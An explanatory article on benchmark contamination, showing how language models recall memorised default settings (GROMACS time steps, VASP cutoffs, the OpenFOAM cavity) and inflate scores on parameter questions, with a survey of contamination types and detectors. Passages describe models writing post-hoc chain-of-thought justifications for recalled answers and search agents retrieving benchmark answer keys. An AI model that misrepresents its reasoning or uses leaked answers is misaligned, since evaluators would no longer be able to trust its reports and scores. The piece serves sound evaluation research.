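# Benchmark contamination and memorised default values: how recall from training data inflates scores on parameter questions

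## Parameter questions, default values and how agents are scored

Benchmark contamination is a recurring problem in testing artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to measure and compare AI systems. Contamination occurs when information about the answers reaches a system by a route other than the ability under test, usually through its training text, and it tends to inflate the score. The problem is especially awkward when tasks ask for technical settings, such as the time step of a simulation or the learning rate that governs how fast a neural network adjusts during training. Many such settings have a usual value that appears repeatedly in the manuals, tutorials and papers used to train language models. A model can then recall the right number from memory while the evaluator credits it with having looked the number up or worked it out.

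A parameter question is one whose answer is a value or setting needed to run a model, simulation, experiment or program. An example is "Which time step suits this simulation of a protein in water?" A default value is the value that applies when nobody chooses another.

### Pretraining, base models and agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a vast collection of adjustable numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that came next in the text more probable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that this stage takes weeks or months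 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What the model can later state about a program's default settings comes from the text it was trained on. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it act, developers wrap it in software called a scaffold or harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a work on how to evaluate such systems, describes a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model carry out tasks. The control program sends the task to the model and checks the reply. If the reply calls for a tool (a search, a calculation, a piece of code), the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The scaffold and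 model together are an agent, and the model is the agent's base model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A good score may therefore depend heavily on the tools or very little.

Two of these terms also have other meanings. Bengio and colleagues use "base model" only for a model that has been pretrained and not trained further, whereas the base model of a working agent has normally gone through post-training as well. Machine-learning researchers call a model's weights its "parameters", but in "parameter question" the word has its ordinary engineering sense of a setting.

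### How retrieval works

Many agents can consult documents while they work. These documents sit in a retrieval index, a searchable store filled before the agent receives any questions. In a common design, software splits each document into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the agent needs information, its base model writes a query. The search software converts the query in the same way and returns the few passages that match it most closely. The control program adds those passages to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer or tries another query. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

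The search can fail because the index lacks the right document or because the document ranks too low to be retrieved. An agent that receives only useless passages may still answer correctly, because the model can also draw on what it learned in training. The record of the run shows the query and the passages, but an evaluator often cannot tell from these alone whether the number came from the passages or from training.

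### Where the usual answers come from

Some usual values are defaults that developers set in their software. GROMACS, for example, is a program for molecular dynamics, a method that computes how atoms move over many tiny time steps. Its reference page for the input file, *Molecular dynamics parameters (.mdp options)*, lists the default time step as 0.001 picoseconds, which is one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). GROMACS uses this value if the user's input file doesn't specify a time step.

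A practitioner asked for the time step, however, may well answer 2 femtoseconds, a figure that comes from convention. In *Different time steps in running simulations*, a thread on a GROMACS forum, one user assumes that 2 femtoseconds is the program's default and asks why the developers chose it. Another replies that GROMACS has no such norm and that the step depends mostly on the force field, the set of formulas for the forces between atoms. According to this reply, most simulations that represent every atom use 2 femtoseconds, and some use 3 or 4 after a change in how the model distributes mass among the atoms. With MARTINI, a force field that lumps several atoms into one particle, 20 or 30 femtoseconds is possible. The first user had evidently seen the conventional value so often that they mistook it for the program's default.

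A convention can also build on a default. VASP, a program that calculates how electrons behave in materials, represents the electrons as a sum of waves, and the user sets an energy cutoff that decides which waves are included. A higher cutoff includes more waves, which makes the result more precise and the calculation slower. No single cutoff would suit every material, so the default is a rule. According to VASP Wiki's *ENCUT*, the default is the largest ENMAX value in the file that describes the chemical elements involved. For a structure relaxation, a calculation in which the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement, the Nanomaterials Modelling Group Prague advises a cutoff of at least 1.3 times that value. *ENCUT convergence testing*, a tutorial on magnesium oxide, gives an example. ENMAX is 200 electronvolts for magnesium and 400 for oxygen, so the cutoff is 1.3 × 400 = 520 electronvolts.

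People can make their results comparable by copying each other's settings. In *Default INCAR settings for the Materials Project*, the forum user linzq asks which cutoff the Materials Project uses, and whether it follows the 1.3 rule, in order to match it. The Materials Project is a large public collection of calculated material properties, so its choices influence many calculations outside the project.

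Textbook test problems supply another kind of default value. The Sod shock tube, which Gary Sod investigated in 1978, is a standard check on programs that simulate gas flow. A membrane divides a tube of gas at rest. In the usual dimensionless units, the gas on the left has density 1 and pressure 1, and the gas on the right has density 0.125 and pressure 0.1. Once the membrane is gone, a shock wave moves right and an expansion wave moves left. The problem has an exact solution, so programmers can check their program's output against it. Anyone who writes a new flow solver is likely to run this case with these values.

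An agent's alternatives to recalling a value depend on where the value came from. An agent cannot derive Sod's 0.125 or the default time step of one femtosecond in GROMACS. People chose those numbers, so an agent that has not memorised them must look them up. But many conventional settings have a rationale that an agent can reconstruct. A bond between carbon and hydrogen vibrates about once every 11 femtoseconds, and a common rule of thumb is to take roughly ten steps per vibration, which gives a step of about one femtosecond. If the simulation holds the bonds to hydrogen rigid, the fastest remaining motions take nearer 20 femtoseconds, and a step of two becomes reasonable. For the cutoff in VASP, an agent could read the ENMAX values and multiply. It would do better to run a convergence test, repeating the calculation at higher and higher cutoffs until the energy stops changing by an amount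 that matters.

An agent that can work out a setting may also notice when the usual one is wrong. VASP's *Energy cutoff and FFT meshes* tells users to choose the cutoff according to the accuracy they need and the data file for their elements, and never to go below the default. *When to set ENCUT (and ENAUG) by hand*, a page from an older VASP manual, describes how the default causes small, avoidable errors when a researcher compares the energies of cobalt, silicon and a compound of the two. By default, the program would use different cutoffs for pure cobalt and pure silicon, and part of the energy difference would come from that mismatch. Using the highest default among the materials for all of them avoids this problem.

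### How a benchmark scores the answer

Anthropic's guide defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success, and a trial as one attempt at it. Evaluators often run several trials, since the same agent can answer differently each time. A grader, usually a short program or a second language model, checks the result against the criteria. For a parameter question, the natural criterion is a reference value in an answer key. Anthropic considers an exact match adequate when a question has one objectively correct answer.

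Numbers usually call for some leeway, which the evaluator expresses as a tolerance. If r is the reference value, a the agent's answer and t the tolerance, the grader accepts the answer when

|a − r| ≤ t × |r|.

*MarkovSim* (2026), which presents an agent for engineering simulations, applies a tolerance of 10 per cent to simulation results, on the grounds that sound models can differ by several per cent when they use different solvers or meshes. The same tolerance applied to a setting with a reference value of 520 electronvolts would accept anything from 468 to 572. It would reject 400, the software default for the same material, and also 450, even if the agent had run a convergence test and found 450 sufficient for the purpose.

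Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It is easy to compute and compare, which partly explains the appeal of questions with numerical answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they set out to measure.

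Contamination adds to that difficulty, and its definition varies. Bengio and colleagues use the term for training on data from benchmark questions that evaluators later use for testing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and derivative discussions, and lists teaching materials among the indirect routes. Parameter questions need the broad definition given at the outset, because a model can learn the answer from a software manual that contains no trace of the question.

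### The inference from a correct value

Suppose an agent has a search tool and a full index of simulation manuals. An evaluator asks it for a suitable time step for an all-atom simulation with rigid bonds to hydrogen, and it answers "2 femtoseconds", which matches the key. The agent may have found the value in a manual. It may have used derivation, which means working out an answer from the conditions of the problem, in this case from the fastest vibration. Or the base model may have produced the most familiar number by recall, which means answering from what it stored in training. The grader awards the same mark in all three cases, so the mark doesn't show whether the agent can find or work out simulation settings.

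Accuracy measures how often the agent gives the reference value. To attribute that accuracy to search or reasoning, an evaluator needs some reason to think that recall would have given a different answer or none. Evaluators can test this directly, for instance by taking the documents away. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define in advance the ability they mean to measure, and to measure its components separately if it has several. The ability to supply correct settings has at least three components, which a single accuracy figure combines.

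NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Suppose an engineering firm wants an agent for its in-house solver, whose settings appear only in internal documents. On a public benchmark of 100 parameter questions, agent A gets 85 right and agent B gets 78, but A's base model could have answered 75 with no documents and B's only 50. If neither agent loses any of those answers when it searches, A gained 10 of a possible 25 answers and B gained 28 of a possible 50. The remaining questions differ between the two agents, and A's may be harder, so the rates of 40 and 56 per cent are only a rough guide. But questions about the firm's solver would resemble those the base models could not answer from memory, so the results suggest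 that B may be the better purchase despite its lower score.

A second firm might reasonably choose A. If its staff run standard software on standard problems, a remembered default will often be correct, and recalling it is faster than searching. The two firms need different abilities from an agent, and neither can tell from a single accuracy figure which ability it is paying for.

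## How default values are memorised and recalled

Popular default values appear many times in language models' training data. One example is the lid-driven cavity, a beginner's case for OpenFOAM, a free fluid-flow simulator. Fluid fills a square box, and the top wall, or lid, slides sideways and drags the fluid round. *Lid-driven cavity flow*, a tutorial in the OpenFOAM documentation, uses a square with sides of 0.1 metres, a grid of 20 by 20 cells, a lid speed of 1 metre per second and a time step of 0.005 seconds.

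The same numbers appear in many other places. CFD Direct's *How do I run the OpenFOAM cavity tutorial?*, part of a second manual for the program, repeats the case almost word for word. Spoken Tutorial's *Setting up a Test Case in OpenFOAM*, a teaching handout, recalculates the time step from the same data, and *Excercise 1*, from a set of online course notes, checks that 0.005 seconds is just small enough. OpenFOAM's tutorial cases also share a lot of standard text. *IteraSim RAG* (Kumar, 2026) describes an agent that sets up OpenFOAM simulations, whose search software has to discard near-identical paragraphs as a result. Outsiders can't count how often the value occurs in a commercial model's training data, but a model that has processed much of the public web has probably processed it many times.

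### Repetition and model size

Each time a passage about the cavity's time step continues with "0.005", pretraining makes that number more likely after similar passages. The effect of one occurrence is usually small, and later training on other text can undo it, but many occurrences build a lasting association between the names of the problem and the setting and the number. This association is stored in the model's weights, not in a table it can look up, and it affects the output only when the preceding text makes the number a likely continuation.

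Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested how repetition affects memorisation. They pretrained pairs of models on the same text, but added passages such as invented biographies, book excerpts and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. They chose the number of copies of each passage at random, from none to 256, so that differences in memorisation could be attributed to repetition rather than to some passages being easier to learn. More copies led to stronger memorisation. After 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion weights inferred missing details with nearly 100 per cent accuracy when the prompt supplied most of the biography, but did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

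The model with 8 billion weights also memorised passages from fewer copies than one with a billion. The same number of copies had a weaker effect when the researchers trained on five times as much text, so memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the text. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. A default that people keep repeating in new tutorials and papers is therefore more likely to be memorised than one that appeared in a burst long ago.

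Handouts and papers usually reword a default instead of copying the manual. Wei and colleagues tested whether rewording weakens memory by training some models on paraphrased biographies. These models could still supply the personal details, and when given only a name, the larger one did better than its counterpart trained on many exact copies. But paraphrases of multiple-choice exam questions did not help the models answer the original questions, so varied wording doesn't always produce knowledge that a model can use. A time step in a tutorial seems closer to a biographical detail than to an exam question, since both are short values attached to a named subject.

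These models are small by commercial standards. Studies of existing models cover a wider range of sizes, but they can't control how often a text is repeated in the training data. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that its measured rate of memorisation rose with the logarithm of the number of copies and of the model's size, so each doubling of either added a roughly constant amount, until very frequent text reached a plateau. *Memory Dial* (2026) also concludes that models memorise frequent text more easily than rare text, although its scores for high- and medium-frequency text differ by only about 2 per cent, and that difference goes against the conclusion.

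Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 of the models, whose sizes and designs made them comparable, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

Here P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for the topic's frequency in the training text), and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The fit gave α = 1.48 and β = 0.46. Making the model ten times larger therefore raises the score as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Size and frequency together accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in quality.

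Larger models also recalled more obscure work. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 listed, the median citation count was 2,419 for the 8-billion-weight version and 806 for the 405-billion-weight version. By analogy, a small model may remember the settings of only the most famous test problems, while a large one may also remember those of minor tutorials. Choosing less familiar problems may therefore prevent recall in a small model but not in a large one.

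The smallest models failed, and one of them, Qwen3 8B, gave references by an author called Smith in all 24 topics, apparently because it defaults to a common surname when it has nothing specific to recall. A model that never learned the right setting for an unusual simulation might likewise give the most common value for settings of that kind. This is conjecture, since Smith and colleagues did not test numerical quantities. They also point out that their results are correlations, so the causal evidence comes mainly from experiments like that of Wei and colleagues.

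### From a stored value to an answer

A model may have stored a value and still fail to give it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from the Technion and Google Research, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately. They tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a benchmark they built with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They collected eight responses to each question with reasoning beforehand and eight without, and graded more than 4 million answers.

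One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model encodes a fact like this, meaning that its weights contain the fact, the researchers recreate the setting in which the model probably first processed it. They give the model the Wikipedia text up to the missing name and ask it to continue, or they follow the text with a direct question. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are correct.

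For recall, the model gets no such help. It has to answer four questions, two about where Oasis played its first gig and two about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and be right more than half the time on each. This is stricter than a benchmark of parameter questions, which normally tests a value once and in one direction, so a model could score well from memory on values that would fail the WikiProfile test.

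GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models in the study, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent. Larger models were mainly better at storing facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor answered fell from 85 per cent at a billion weights to 23 per cent at 27 billion. Newer models have overtaken all of these and probably store at least as much.

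A fact's popularity had a modest effect on whether a model encoded it and a large effect on whether the model could recall it. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. GPT-5 encoded 98.4 per cent of the popular facts and 90.7 per cent of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 77.8 per cent of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 52.9 per cent of the rare ones. For GPT-4.1, the recall figures were 78.7 and 59.2 per cent. If the same pattern holds for settings, a model will readily recall the time step of the cavity tutorial, but may fail to recall the setting of a little-used solver even if it is stored in the weights. Kumar's agent guards against such failures by including reference notes on standard settings in every prompt.

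Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap. It raised GPT-5's recall of rare facts by 26.4 percentage points, to 79.3 per cent, and its recall of popular facts by 16 points, to 93.8 per cent. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts that it had not encoded. The researchers conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model recall what it has already stored.

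If an agent answers more parameter questions correctly when it reasons first, some of the improvement could come from better recall, though an evaluator may take it as a sign of derivation. WikiProfile can't show how much, because it tests encyclopaedic facts that nobody can calculate, such as where Oasis first played, while a competent engineer can often calculate a parameter such as a time step.

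### Wording and competing information

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in recall between questions that kept close to Wikipedia's phrasing and questions in more natural language, but the order of the question did matter. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. A question that names the cavity and asks for the time step follows the order of the manuals, so it suits recall well.

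Wording had much larger effects when the prompt contained a conflicting answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that made a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same fact. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, but model families differed widely. For Qwen3-14B, the rate of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course". When the researchers replaced the one-line falsehood with a coherent passage that elaborated on it, every model moved towards the answer in the prompt.

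An agent faces a similar conflict when it retrieves a manual that recommends an unusual value, because its base model remembers the usual default. A bare number in the manual may influence the answer less than a paragraph that explains it. The comparison is imperfect, since a model has good reason to reject London as the capital of Poland but none to reject a time step that is unusual and correct. Still, the experiment shows that a model may not take its answer from the right document even when that document is in the prompt.

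### Knowledge that a model does not apply

To derive a setting, a model needs the relevant principle and has to apply it without a reminder. In *SocraticAgent*, a paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these two requirements using lists of the facts needed to answer questions in three commonsense reasoning benchmarks. When asked to explain each fact by itself, capable models did so correctly for 90 to 97 per cent of the facts. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B the original questions, and only 57 to 64 per cent of the facts appeared in the models' written reasoning.

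Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to models failing to recall knowledge they have, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. Even when the prompt contained the necessary facts, the models' written reasoning covered only 68 to 74 per cent of them, so the models probably left out facts that they had used or did not need. The first test was also easier because it named the fact in question. However, the models answered more questions correctly when an added procedure made them list the relevant knowledge first. Llama's average accuracy rose from 65.9 to 76.8 per cent, which suggests that at least some of the unused knowledge would have been useful.

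The range of 57 to 64 per cent comes from two small models and questions of everyday knowledge, so it may not apply to larger models or to simulation settings. But the study suggests how a model could give the wrong time step despite having the knowledge to find the right one. A model might correctly explain the stability condition for a flow solver when asked about it, yet give the usual number without applying that condition when asked only for a time step.

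### The cavity with a different grid

The condition that fixes the cavity's time step involves the Courant number, which measures how many cells the fluid crosses in one step. If U is the speed of the fluid, Δt the time step and Δx the width of a cell, then

Co = U × Δt / Δx.

OpenFOAM's tutorial states that the solver needs a Courant number below 1 throughout the box in order to be accurate and stable, and it uses exactly 1 as the limit for its calculation. The fluid moves fastest next to the lid, where its speed approaches 1 metre per second. Twenty cells share a side of 0.1 metres, so each is 0.1 / 20 = 0.005 metres wide. Setting the Courant number to 1 and solving for the time step gives

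Δt = Co × Δx / U = 1 × 0.005 / 1 = 0.005 seconds.

This is the largest step the condition allows. In practice it leaves a small margin, because the fluid in the top row of cells moves slightly slower than the lid. In the tutorial's log for a less viscous fluid, with the same grid and time step, the highest Courant number is 0.84.

A model will answer 0.005 seconds whether it remembers the tutorial or does this calculation. If the question instead specifies 40 cells per side, each cell is half as wide and the calculation gives 0.0025 seconds. The remembered value is still 0.005 seconds, and using it would let the fluid near the lid cross up to two cells in a single step, twice the limit.

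| Cells per side | Cell width (m) | Derived time step (s) | Remembered time step (s) | Courant number with the remembered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.003125 | 0.003125 | 0.005 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 2 |

The grid of 40 cells makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it is a poor test of an actual model. The tutorial later refines the grid to 40 by 40 cells and halves the time step to 0.0025 seconds, so a model could have memorised that value too. Course slides by Nilsson, of Chalmers University of Technology, also describe a script that uses 0.0025 seconds, with 41 cells per side, although the calculation gives about 0.00244 for that grid. With 32 cells, the calculation gives 0.003125 seconds, which a model is unlikely to have memorised for this problem. Evaluators can build whole tests from changes of this kind, and have reason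 to, because simulation benchmarks often reuse tutorials. *CFDLLMBench* (2025), for example, derives 110 of its cases from 11 tutorials.

Even a model that answers 0.003125 relies partly on memory, because it learned the Courant condition in training. The answer still counts as derived, since the model worked it out from the grid and the speed in the question.

Agents can also copy old settings from files into new problems, without recalling them from training data. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that had to simulate flow past an off-centre cylinder. The agent had been told to start from existing cases, so it reused the grid from a tutorial it found on disk, but it did not update the cylinder's offset or the region of fluid around it. Reusing a remembered time step on a finer grid is the same kind of error, and an evaluator who sees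 only the final settings could not tell whether the agent had copied or recalled them.

### Why a written rationale does not settle the matter

A model can reproduce the Courant calculation for the standard cavity from memory, along with the time step, because the manuals print the calculation beside the value and Spoken Tutorial's handout repeats it with the same numbers. Many models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. An evaluator who sees the calculation there can't safely conclude that the model derived the time step.

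A model may also reach an answer before it begins its chain of thought, then write a justification for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning. It cites earlier experiments in which researchers removed the chain of thought or replaced it with an incorrect one. On some tasks the models still gave the same answer, so the written steps can't have been necessary for those answers.

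Researchers can deliberately train this behaviour into a model. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training prompts that state the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning that leads to it. Researchers can then use the resulting model to test detection methods. This training shows that a model can learn to write reasoning for an answer it was given, but not how often ordinary models do the same with a value they remember.

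The absence of a rationale isn't conclusive either, because a model may divide 0.1 by 20 without writing the division down. A rationale is most useful to an evaluator when it doesn't fit the problem. Suppose an agent recommends 0.005 seconds for the grid of 40 cells and explains that this keeps the Courant number at 1. The Courant number would actually be 1 × 0.005 / 0.0025 = 2. The explanation comes from the original tutorial, and the recommended value very likely does too.

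## Which kinds of contamination are involved, and what exposure detectors can catch

A model can learn the cavity's time step from tutorials without seeing a benchmark question. Most contamination detectors look for traces of the test questions, and the usual precaution is to keep those questions secret. How much detection or secrecy helps with parameter questions depends on the kind of contamination.

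### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types by the remedy each one defeats. They first distinguish between information about the answer that reaches the system during training and information that reaches it during the test. Information from training can concern the question itself, the documents behind it, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern of such questions. The table applies their types to simulation settings.

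| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question and answer, in any form, including a paraphrase or translation | Keep the questions out of the training data | A forum post that reproduces a benchmark question and its answer |
| Derivative | The documents from which someone wrote the question | Track the sources, or write questions that combine several of them | The manual that states a default time step |
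| Temporal | The outcome of something still open when the author wrote the question | Ask only about matters still open when training ended | A published study that settles which cutoff a new material needs |
| Distributional | The pattern that the questions share | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, or generate new questions | Hundreds of exercises that give a speed and a cell width and ask for a time step |
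| Acquired | The answer itself, during the test | Isolate the run, remove stray answers and read the record | An answer key that the agent finds online |

The usual remedy for each type of contamination doesn't prevent the next type. Keeping questions secret doesn't keep the manuals they are based on out of the training data. Tracking those sources doesn't help if a later event revealed the answer, and a question written after training ended may still follow an old template. Precautions taken during training can't stop an agent from finding the answer during the test.

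Acquired contamination can occur whenever an agent has a search tool. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents did so for about 3 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, and about 1 per cent of those in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 per cent. At a rate of 3 per cent, that would change the overall score by half a percentage point at most, though Han and colleagues suspect that other websites leak answers too. Their definition covers only clues derived from the evaluation set, so it excludes finding a time step in the GROMACS manual, which is what a retrieval benchmark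 is supposed to measure. Evaluators who use a fixed index can avoid the problem by keeping the questions and the answer key out of it.

It is less clear whether different people would apply the five types in the same way. Angulo and colleagues built a disclosure form around them and had two outside coders assess published evaluations. The coders mostly agreed about derivative contamination, but only because the documents hardly ever discussed it. Of the 38 documents in the final analysis, none fully reported how the evaluation dealt with public source material, and only 11 per cent mentioned it.

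### Why a private test set does not help

Memorised defaults are mainly derivative contamination. Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if it would not. Suppose an engineer writes 100 questions from the GROMACS reference page and stores them on a computer with no internet connection. One question asks for the program's default time step. No model has been trained on that question, but any model trained on the public page may have stored the answer, 0.001 picoseconds. The value has to be public because users of the program need it, so hiding the question does not prevent the exposure.

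Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark that draws on published case reports. They consider it contaminated from its creation, and they expect the same problem wherever experts must publicly document the correct answer before anyone can test for it. Simulation settings fit that description well. By the same rule, a benchmark question that repeats a tutorial almost word for word is still derivative contamination if the tutorial came first.

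Private test sets are useful. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes benchmarks that developers can reach only through an evaluation server, which is meant to limit leaks of the questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that restricted benchmarks may still enter training indirectly, for instance when one model learns from another's output. Even keeping the questions perfectly secret would not remove the default value from the model's weights.

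The remedies for derivative contamination are harder to apply. An evaluator could use documents that have never been public, such as the manual of a company's own solver, or ask questions that no single source answers, although these no longer test simple lookup. Evaluators can also easily misjudge which questions qualify. For example, a public tutorial prints the VASP cutoff for magnesium oxide, even though working it out seems to require one source for the ENMAX values and another for the 1.3 rule.

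Some of the contamination in parameter questions is distributional. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of one kind with a model that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason about the next question, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. A model that has seen many exercises on the Courant number could find the time step for the cavity with 32 cells per side in the same way. It would still have applied the Courant condition correctly, so the result would mislead only if the evaluator presented it as evidence that the model can analyse an unfamiliar solver.

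### Expertise or contamination

Some people would not count recalling a default value as contamination. An engineer who answers "2 femtoseconds" without opening a manual is showing experience, and developers train models on manuals so that the models will know such things. Bengio and colleagues' narrow definition supports this view, since a manual contains no benchmark questions.

*RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding research papers, makes a similar argument. Models may have seen some of its papers in training, but recalling an isolated passage is generally not enough, because the questions require them to find and combine evidence from across a long document. A broader version of the argument is that developers no longer need models to handle unfamiliar tasks, because they can include all common tasks in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this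 a fundamental objection to their own work in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They accept it as valid, provided evaluators say openly that they have given up the separation between training and test data.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing the exact questions from training data is not enough if the data still contains related information that points to the right answer. A default value listed in a manual is clearly information of this kind. Taken literally, though, this standard would count almost any test of knowledge as contaminated, including a geography quiz if the training data contained an atlas.

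Angulo and colleagues offer a way to decide between these positions. In their view, earlier access to information is contamination only if it lets the system reach the score by a route other than the ability claimed. The same correct answer can therefore be legitimate under one claim and contaminated under another:

- If an evaluator claims that a model knows the conventional settings of common software, recall is the ability under test. Training on manuals is legitimate, and training on the answer key is not.
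- If the claim is that an agent can find settings in the documents it receives, a remembered value bypasses the search and contaminates the result.
- If the claim is that an agent can derive settings, remembering the value is contamination but remembering the Courant condition is not.

Evaluators sometimes claim only that an agent supplies correct settings, however it gets them. Recall is then acceptable, but the score applies only to problems like those in the benchmark.

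The expertise argument therefore holds for a test of knowledge but not for a test of search or derivation. The defence in *RPC-Bench* does not apply to parameter questions either, because their answers are isolated facts. Expertise also includes noticing when the standard value is wrong, as in the VASP comparison of cobalt and silicon, and a benchmark of standard problems doesn't test that. Those who allege contamination must, for their part, show that the evaluator claimed to measure more than knowledge. If a benchmark reports accuracy on parameter questions without naming the ability being tested, the score cannot settle the dispute.

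### Comparing test questions with training text

Exposure detectors are methods for checking whether a model's training data included particular test material. The most direct method searches the training data for matching text. OpenAI looked for shared 13-word sequences when it evaluated GPT-3 and shared 50-character strings when it evaluated GPT-4. The GPT-3 check flagged more than 90 per cent of the examples in some benchmarks, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*.

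Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they search the public web instead, which misses a lot of contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tests of the models' behaviour found signs of memorisation in science and technology questions at a rate about 38 percentage points higher than web searches did.

Reworded test questions are difficult to find even with full access to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, and looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. They call training on such examples "soft contamination". They ranked texts by similarity of meaning across all of the post-training data and a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining data, then had a language model judge the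 closest matches. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a CodeForces set of competition programming tasks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.87 per cent for CodeForces and 0.57 per cent for MBPP.

The researchers also measured how such duplicates affect scores. They wrote four variants of each question in one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, and trained three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were these variants. The models then scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher on the other half of the benchmark than they did after training without the variants. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because its accuracy fell after training without the variants. On a benchmark of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates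 barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy, so the gains don't hold for every benchmark. Still, the MuSR results show that training on one set of questions can raise a model's score on others it has never seen, which is distributional contamination.

A manual is harder to match to a parameter question than a semantic duplicate is, because it gives the answer without stating the problem. A question about the time step for a cavity with 20 cells per side may share no 13-word sequence with the OpenFOAM tutorial. An auditor could search for "0.005" instead, but would also flag unrelated documents that contain the number.

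### Models that reproduce the test

Exposure is much easier to establish when a model reproduces the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four publicly available pretrained models. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote more questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and their reference solutions. In one case it also copied a spelling mistake.

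The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The adjusted score is deliberately harsh, since a model might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them.

This method gives strong evidence of direct contamination because it counts only complete matches of question and answer. For the same reason, a clean result does little to rule out recall on parameter questions. A model could have memorised every default in the OpenFOAM documentation and still reproduce nothing from a benchmark written last week.

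### Likelihood tests and reinforcement learning

Another group of detectors uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text. Pretraining makes the text it covers more probable, so unusually high probabilities may be a sign of exposure. The simplest version computes the loss,

L(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where x is a text of T fragments and p is the probability of each fragment given those before it. A low loss means that the model predicts the text well. A variant called Min-K% considers only the least probable fragments, on the assumption that memorised text contains few surprises. LiRA, a more demanding method, compares the model with a reference model, which helps to distinguish memorised text from text that is easy to predict anyway.

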